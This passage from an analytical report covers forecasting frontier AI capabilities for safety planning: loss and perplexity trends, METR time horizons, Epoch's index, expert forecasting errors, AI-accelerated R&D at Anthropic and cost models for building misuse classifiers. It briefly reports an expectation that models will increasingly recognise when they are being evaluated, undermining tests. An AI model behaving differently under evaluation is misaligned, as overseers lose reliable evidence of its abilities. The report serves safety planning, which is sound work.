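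The study covered only multiple-choice tests, and its largest models had about 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. But across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the data, predictability declined in the same order at least 82% of the time. A developer that uses multiple-choice biology questions as a quick check shouldn't expect to forecast the next model's score accurately, even from a perfect forecast of its loss.

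Compute triggers can miss gains made after pretraining, and these gains also weaken the link between loss and ability. They mattered less when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI found that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that on multiple-choice exams the pretrained model did as well on average as the version fine-tuned with human feedback. Gains after pretraining became more important once developers trained models to reason at length and use tools.

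### Forecasting a skill before it appears

If small models score no better than chance, their results contain no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues looked for a way to use only models that don't yet have a skill to forecast when it will emerge, meaning when models will first do better than chance.

Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in a prompt can often do it after fine-tuning, and that even weaker models can succeed with more fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning therefore reveals the skill in earlier models than prompting does, and using more data reveals it earlier still.

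They represented emergence as a flat line followed by a slope:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.

*B* is the score from guessing, *A* is how steeply the score improves, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. A model with a loss above *E* can only guess. They then fitted a curve for how *E* moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

E(D) = k × (log D)^p + m,

where *k*, *p* and *m* are constants estimated from the data. With many examples, *E* is high and weak models succeed. As *D* shrinks, *E* falls. The researchers fine-tuned models on smaller and smaller sets, often down to a few hundred examples, and followed the curve to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. That gives the loss at which a future model should be able to do the task without any fine-tuning.

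Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a set of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. To get models of different strengths, they used copies saved at intervals during training. The four tasks were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, common-sense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. They predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tasks. In some cases they could do this using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear.

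A fourfold lead in compute gives about six months of warning if compute grows 15x a year, which is enough for the hypothetical four-month classifier if the company runs the experiments quickly. At 81x a year, it gives only 3.8 months, and the classifier would be late. Fourfold was also the best result. The researchers calculate a range of uncertainty as well, and it has a moderately long tail, so a skill could appear far from the most likely point.

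The test was retrospective, since larger models could already do all four tasks. A dangerous skill would be harder to forecast this way. The developer would need hundreds of good examples of, say, help with a biological weapon, and by fine-tuning on them it would deliberately create the kind of model it is trying to guard against. Long tasks with tools are also quite different from short questions with known answers, although Snell and colleagues extended the method to a difficult set of programming problems.

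The fine-tuned models are useful evidence even if the extrapolation fails. Someone who stole the weights, or downloaded them legally, could do the same fine-tuning. If a current model can do a dangerous task after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the developer learns about the risk from theft today as well as about its next model.

All of this requires the developer to choose a task in advance. It gives no warning of a skill that nobody thought to test.

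### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI has since published figures that connect loss to abilities across several generations of its models. They appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released on 22 November 2026. He argues that loss is the best single measure of progress because most of a model's abilities originate in pretraining. Following the argument of a proof helps a model predict the next line, so a model that gets better at predicting may acquire abilities that nobody specifically trained. Later training and prompting bring them out.

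The table lists his figures. The third column converts each one into the typical probability the model gives to the right token. This probability is e^(−loss) if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
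| Recent models | below 0.80 | at least 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small differences seem to represent large changes between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08. In the worked example, slightly misjudging the curve moved the forecast by 0.07, which is almost a whole generation of models.

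OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, it began getting one answer after another to long-standing questions. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar burst of discoveries as soon as 2027. He attributes the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only in small part to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

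He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, so OpenAI's existing tests may become less reliable at the same time as the new capabilities appear.

A safety team can use this forecast to decide when to be alert, but not what to prepare for. The forecast might justify broader testing or tighter control of the weights. But a company can't collect training examples for a misuse classifier until it knows what misuse the classifier has to stop.

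No one identified the earlier thresholds in advance either. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, said: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The range from 0.68 to 0.70 therefore comes from a pattern that OpenAI recognised afterwards, in a handful of models. Exame (2026) points out that the range is an extrapolation, not the level at which Pachocki wants companies to stop under the common limits he proposes.

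Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances made outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the floor, the *c* in the formula, for OpenAI's test data.

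Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to predict when a model will reach the next range. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and OpenAI wants to reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.69. It needs about 5 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, 23 times as much if the floor is 0.5, and more than 300 times as much if the floor is 0.6. If effective compute grows 15x a year, those increases would take 7 months, 14 months and just over two years. These values are invented, and in a real fit *b* would change along with the floor, which would bring the dates closer together. Near the floor, as Pachocki notes, loss will seem to improve more slowly, while smaller gains correspond to larger jumps in ability. A developer could mistake the slowdown for a plateau in what its models can do.

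### Comparing scores between companies

Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token, because the same uncertainty is spread over more tokens.

For example, suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 230. If the first company's tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 300, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, the first model would look like GPT-4 and the second would look almost ready to solve open mathematics problems.

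A known solution to this part of the problem is to divide by the length of the original text, in characters or bytes, instead of the number of tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes both approaches. In the example, each model would score 0.33 bits per byte. OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokenisers isn't hard.

The test data are more difficult to share. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the figures come from code inside OpenAI, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Other companies can't normally run their models on it. Pachocki says he chose this snapshot because OpenAI relies on these numbers most. A model could also improve more at predicting OpenAI's style of programming than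 at predicting, for example, virology papers, so the score may be a better guide to risks in software than in biology. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

Microsoft provided one direct comparison by running its own pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code, with OpenAI's permission. The result was 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies use the same tokeniser. Suleyman said comparisons between other companies might need bits per byte and different test data.

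That result could help test Pachocki's larger claim. As thezvi notes, loss and mathematical ability might have improved together because everything about the models was improving. Within OpenAI's own series, the effect of better prediction is hard to separate from the effects of newer training methods and more reasoning time. If Microsoft and OpenAI gave their two base models similar further training and the resulting models had similar abilities, the case that lower loss causes greater ability would be stronger. If the abilities differed widely, a score of 0.819 would be less informative than it looks.

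Even comparable perplexity scores have limits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can predict a common mistake well because people make it so often.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The most serious objection comes from OpenAI's own chart. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores.

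GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode, and that its rating in competitive programming was below the fifth percentile. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks in four programming languages. It also scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6% four weeks earlier. The tests for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were different, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

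A safety team that tracked only pretraining loss from 2023 to the end of 2025 would have seen little change. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

That conclusion may go slightly too far, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so pretraining could have improved even if the line on the chart is flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that there is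 little test data.

Even with a corrected chart, loss would still be an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. Pachocki agrees that reasoning adds abilities without lowering loss. He also thinks capabilities mostly originate in pretraining, and both can be true, since GPT-4 may have had abilities in 2023 that OpenAI only later learned to bring out. But a developer needs to know what people can do with a model now.

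According to thezvi, pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, with a large fall in loss by GPT-6.2 and a further gap between that model and OpenAI's next internal one. Loss is therefore a more useful measure than it was in 2025. A developer can use it during pretraining to spot an unusually large step beyond the last model, before reinforcement learning makes the new model's abilities easier to test. The developer can then start slow tests and book outside experts early. Losses are comparable only if the test text and tokeniser stay the same, so when either changes, the developer has to measure its older models again.

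## Predicting capabilities from trends and expert judgement

Loss figures are hard to compare across developers, but dozens of models from many companies have scores on the same tasks. A forecaster can plot those scores against release dates and extend the trend, or ask experts what they expect. Outsiders can use both methods because neither requires access to a training run. Since 2024, both have underestimated the pace of progress more often than they have overestimated it, though there are exceptions for each.

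### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 because ordinary benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace a test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. METR's solution was to rate each task by how long it takes a human expert. The tasks range from a set of 66 pieces of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours.

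METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These give an *s* of about 0.58, which puts the 90% horizon at seven minutes. A company that wants to hand over work unchecked needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can try a break-in twenty times and tell at once whether it worked can manage with a low one. The 50% horizon is therefore usually more relevant to misuse.

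METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which assumes a constant doubling time. Its first estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. In January 2026 it repeated the analysis after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, reports that the faster trend held up and puts it at 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

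Later models therefore fit METR's tentative note well and the original trend line badly. A safety team in 2025 that assumed seven months per doubling would have expected models to handle tasks ten times as long in 23 months. At the newer pace, this would take 12 months, so the team would have lost almost half of the warning time it expected.

A single release is weak evidence of whether the pace has changed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, though within the margin of error, and on or just below it at 80%. The margins are wide. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit was over 20 hours, about four times the central estimate, a gap of two doublings or about seven months of progress at the newer pace. METR attributed this wide margin to limited test data.

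In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks it is a mistake to measure difficulty by how long people take. A person might need hours to add ten thousand numbers, while a computer does it instantly. His objection is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general intelligence. It matters less for a trend within one kind of work, where METR gives successive models similar tasks. But the tasks are mostly software tasks, so a biosecurity team can learn very little from them.

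### Two doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. These doubling times imply growth of 2.8x and 5.9x a year, respectively.

Suppose a company's best model can complete security tasks that take an expert two hours, and the company wants stronger safeguards running before a model can complete 16-hour tasks. That threshold is three doublings away. If the company's measurement of the current model is off by a factor of two, which it could be in either direction, the threshold is two or four doublings away instead.

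| Current model's true horizon | Doublings to 16 hours | Months at 8 per doubling | Months at 4.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 32 | 19 |

If the company had used the November estimate, it would have expected to reach the threshold in two years. Three months later, the same calculation gave 14 months. Measurement error matters about as much as the choice of trend, since an error of one doubling shifts the forecast by five to eight months.

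Two later models exceeded both trends. If the company's next model were one doubling above the faster line, its models would reach the threshold 4.7 months sooner than the last column shows. Two models are too few to establish a third doubling time, but they do show that the faster estimate wasn't a worst case.

### Epoch's capabilities index

Time horizons need tasks that METR has timed people on. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead relies on existing benchmarks, which Epoch AI says tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. The statistical method that links them, item response theory, is also used to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, a model's score on a benchmark is

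score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are a problem. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 40 points above that difficulty scores 98%, and one 60 points above scores 99.8%. The last two models differ greatly in capability, but their scores differ by less than two percentage points, which a few badly written questions could hide.

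Forecasters must also choose what shape of trend to fit to the index. Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. For METR's time horizon, it found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared seven shapes: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line that can change slope, and four curves that bend upward. These shapes can fit past data about equally well but give quite different dates for reaching a future score.

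Extrapolating from the wrong trend can produce large errors. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models without reasoning, the top score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in early February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. Extending that line would have given a score of about 143 by 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out with 154. The line wouldn't have reached 154 until January 2027, more than a year later. Epoch recalculates its scores, but the changes are too small to explain an 11-point error. A careful forecaster in February 2025 would have known about OpenAI's o1 and given reasoning models a separate line, but the next change in training methods may not be visible so early.

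One overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index on its release, but it scored 170 on mathematics and only 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A team worried about cyberattacks might have done better to follow the software score. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

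### Predicting one test from others

A safety team usually wants to forecast something more specific than an index, such as the share of a set of hacking exercises that an agent will complete. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to do this with about 100 public models, without training new ones. The researchers found that a few underlying factors explained nearly all the variation in the models' benchmark scores, and that within each model family these factors improved steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from the factors.

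The researchers tested the method by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent fairly accurately from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This is a meaningful test, but it is easier than a safety team's task because GPT-4 already existed and the researchers could look up its scores. For a future model, the team would also have to forecast the benchmark scores.

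In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods, using data from 38 models to test how well each method predicted later results from earlier ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability and then used it to predict the score. For their own forecast, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, and then used the rating to predict the model's score as an agent.

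"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the beginning of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on that benchmark. The best agent therefore failed on 19% of problems, nearly half as many again as the 13% predicted. The forecast was about six percentage points too high, although the paper had warned that it might be too low because it left out recent gains from giving models more computation per question.

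Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% for agents without specialised software or much elicitation, which is 33 points below their forecast for the best agents on the same date. A developer that forecasts from lightly elicited tests could be wrong by much more than six points, however good its trend line is.

### The record of human forecasters

Experts can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, but they have been slow to anticipate some important results.

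For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predictions on many kinds of questions. Participants estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that an AI could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work.

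The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. For that scenario, the median estimate fell to 0.4% with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and strong safeguards on AI models.

Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute didn't expect AI to match virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, checked existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so. These experts were wrong by at least five years, and had misjudged existing models as well as future ones. A company that waited until the date most experts predicted would have introduced its biology safeguards years after releasing the model.

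The 1.5% figure is much harder to check. Epidemics on that scale are rare, so several years without one would provide little evidence about the estimate's accuracy. A model that does well on written questions may also be less useful to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The study provides strong evidence that experts misjudged a test result, but its estimate of the resulting danger rests only on opinion.

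The Institute found a similar error in an earlier tournament it ran in 2022. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research within about two years. Two of them graded the scenario in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a change expected in 12 months would take more than 18. A safety team that had planned around the scenario would have prepared earlier than it needed to.

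By November 2026, however, thezvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. This doesn't prove the earlier grading wrong, because the two assessments used different measures at different times. The article also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Events that same year surprised even these well-informed people.

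### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of these staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

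The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public index's. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may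 have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had previously published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer models that had not been released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A forecaster who uses only public models therefore works with data that are months old and lacks the data points that best show whether progress has accelerated.

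METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight. That seems right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

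Readers can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for them, since a company that had just joined calls for a slowdown had little to gain from agreeing that it was speeding up.

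The range matters because Anthropic's policy treats AI doubling the rate of progress as a warning sign, and that threshold is near the middle of the range. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome of a policy that relies on the difference will depend on how the company words its judgement.

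Faster progress also shortens every other forecast. Suppose a trend from before October 2025 implies that a model will cross some threshold in 12 months. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the model will cross it in about nine months. At twice the pace it will take six months, and at three times the pace it will take four, which is the lead time of the hypothetical classifier. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the following year, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

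### From a date to a range of dates

A safety team should therefore forecast a range of arrival dates for each threshold. The company with the two-hour security model could start with the table's range of 9 to 32 months. Based on two real models, the next model might be one doubling above the trend, which would lower the early end to just under five months. The team might then estimate a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within five months, a 50% chance within 14 and a 90% chance within 32.

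These probabilities are judgements, because the data don't determine them. Forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred between 2024 and 2026, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously. Moving every date even earlier would overcorrect, because the 4.7-month doubling time already includes some of the acceleration that earlier forecasts missed.

A range is also easier to revise. Suppose that after three months the company tests a new internal model and finds a horizon of six hours. The slower trend predicted 2.6 hours by then and the faster one 3.1, so the model is about one doubling ahead of the faster trend. At the trend rates, the threshold is now 1.4 doublings away, or seven to eleven months. Another jump of the same size could bring it within two months, which would be too soon to finish the four-month classifier in time.

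## Acting on a forecast or waiting for evidence

A company that sees a 10% chance of its next model crossing a threshold can build the safeguard now, wait until it has tested the finished model, or do part of the work now and the rest only if the test shows danger. The right choice depends on the odds, how long the safeguard takes to build, the consequences of launching late, and how far the company can trust its test.

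### What each choice costs

All numbers in this comparison are illustrative. A company plans to launch a model in six months and to test the finished version two weeks before launch. It may need a safeguard, a misuse classifier that takes four months to build and costs 1 unit. Each month of delay to the launch costs 2 units, and *p* is the chance that the model crosses the threshold. In the simplest case, the test is always right, and the company never launches a dangerous model without the classifier.

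If the company builds now, it pays 1 whatever the model turns out to be, and the classifier is ready two months before launch.

If the developer waits for evidence, it incurs no cost when the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer starts work on the classifier two weeks before the planned launch date and finishes 3.5 months after it. The delay costs 7 and the classifier costs 1, so waiting costs 8*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous.

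The company can also prepare by spending 0.3 now on collecting examples, designing the classifier and booking testers. That leaves 1.5 months of work at a cost of 0.7. If the test then shows danger, the launch is a month late, and the company bears a cost of 2 for the delay and 0.7 for the remaining work. Preparing therefore costs 0.3 + 2.7*p* on average.

Waiting is cheapest if *p* is below about 6%, preparing if it is between about 6% and 26%, and building now if it is higher. The company with the two-hour security model estimated a 10% chance of crossing its threshold within five months, so on these figures it should prepare.

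If the model is dangerous, seven eighths of the cost of waiting comes from the delay, so the best choice depends heavily on how long the classifier takes to build. If it took two weeks, waiting would cost only *p* and would always be the best choice. If it took two months, waiting would cost 4*p*, and building now would cost less only if *p* were above 25%. At four months, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

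### When the test can miss a dangerous model

Suppose instead that the test misses one dangerous model in five, perhaps because of poor elicitation. The company then launches on time without a classifier, and the harm costs 50. Waiting now costs

*p* × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 50) = 16.4*p*,

and preparing costs

0.3 + *p* × (0.8 × 2.7 + 0.2 × 50) = 0.3 + 12.16*p*.

Building now still costs 1, provided the company switches the classifier on at launch whatever the test shows, and the classifier works.

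| Chance of crossing (*p*) | Build now | Wait, perfect test | Prepare, perfect test | Wait, test misses 1 in 5 | Prepare, test misses 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 3.28 | 2.73 |
| 40% | 1 | 3.20 | 1.38 | 6.56 | 5.16 |

Building now becomes the option with the lowest expected loss when *p* is above about 6%, and waiting has the lowest below that. Preparing never does, because it shortens the delay after the test finds a danger but doesn't help with the dangerous models the test misses, which now account for most of the expected loss. With these numbers, preparing stops being worthwhile once the test misses more than about one dangerous model in six.

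A company that waits risks a long delay in return for the chance to skip the classifier if the model is safe. The less reliable the test, the less that chance is worth, because a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the company can safely do without the classifier. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, building now would be cheaper than waiting at any *p* above 3.4%. If it missed all of them, the threshold would be 2%, and the five-and-a-half-month wait would provide no information.

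False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If the test wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, the company would sometimes delay a harmless launch by 3.5 months. At a *p* of 5%, that would add 0.76 to the cost of waiting, raising it to about 1.6, well above the cost of building now.

The harm estimate of 50 matters as much as the error rate. If the harm were 500, building now would be the best choice above about 1%. If it were 5, preparing would again be the best choice from about 7% to 22%. A company can measure how long a classifier takes to build and knows roughly what a month's delay costs, but it has no comparable way to measure the harm from an attack that hasn't happened.

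### The cost to legitimate users

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier costs nothing to run. In practice it blocks some harmless requests, and it does so from the first day if the company switches it on without proof that the model is dangerous. Suppose these mistakes cost 2 before the next model replaces this one. Building the classifier now and running it regardless of the test result then costs 3 in total.

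Waiting costs 18*p*, because the company pays the extra 2 only when the test finds a danger. Preparing costs 0.3 + 13.76*p*. Waiting is therefore cheapest when *p* is below about 7%, preparing is cheapest from about 7% to 20%, and building now is cheapest above that. If the classifier has a running cost, preparing is worthwhile again even with the unreliable test.

The company could also build the classifier early and leave it switched off unless the test showed danger. This avoids the delay and the needless blocking, but the company again relies on a test that misses one danger in five, so the expected loss is 1 + 11.6*p*. With these numbers, this option never has the lowest expected loss.

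A company may also build the wrong safeguard. An early classifier might cover questions about known viruses when the model's real strength turns out to be designing new ones. Suppose one in three early classifiers covers the wrong danger, and the company finds out only from the final test and has to start again. Even with a perfect test and no running cost, building now then costs 1 + 2.67*p*, which is more than preparing costs at every value of *p*. This comparison assumes that the preparation is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. That is probably true of hiring people who can try to break a classifier, but not of writing thousands of example questions about one family of viruses.

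### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied this kind of decision long before AI developers faced it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth undeveloped. Development can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still develop the land later. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value or quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and it exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

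Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, and E is the average over everything that might happen. In the first term the owner learns the benefits and then chooses. In the second, the owner chooses on the averages. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns first can always make the same choice as someone who doesn't.

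The company with the six-month launch has an option of this kind. Its classifier takes four months to build, so it can put off the decision for two months and still have the classifier ready for launch. Suppose *p* is 10%, the final test misses one danger in five and the classifier costs nothing to run. Building now is then the best immediate choice, at a cost of 1. But the company could use the two months to run an early test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the test would flag 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones.

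A flagged model therefore has a 28% chance of being dangerous, and the company should build at once. An unflagged model has a 4% chance, so waiting for the final test has an expected cost of 16.4 × 0.04, or about 0.66. A quarter of models are flagged, so the average cost is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.74. The option to decide in two months is worth about 0.26, which is the most the company should pay for the early test.

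This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same weak prompting, they may miss the same dangerous models. In the worst case, the early test also misses every danger that the final test misses. Waiting after a good early result would then cost 1.44, so the company should build regardless of the early result, and the early test has no value. A second test is most useful if different people run it using a different method.

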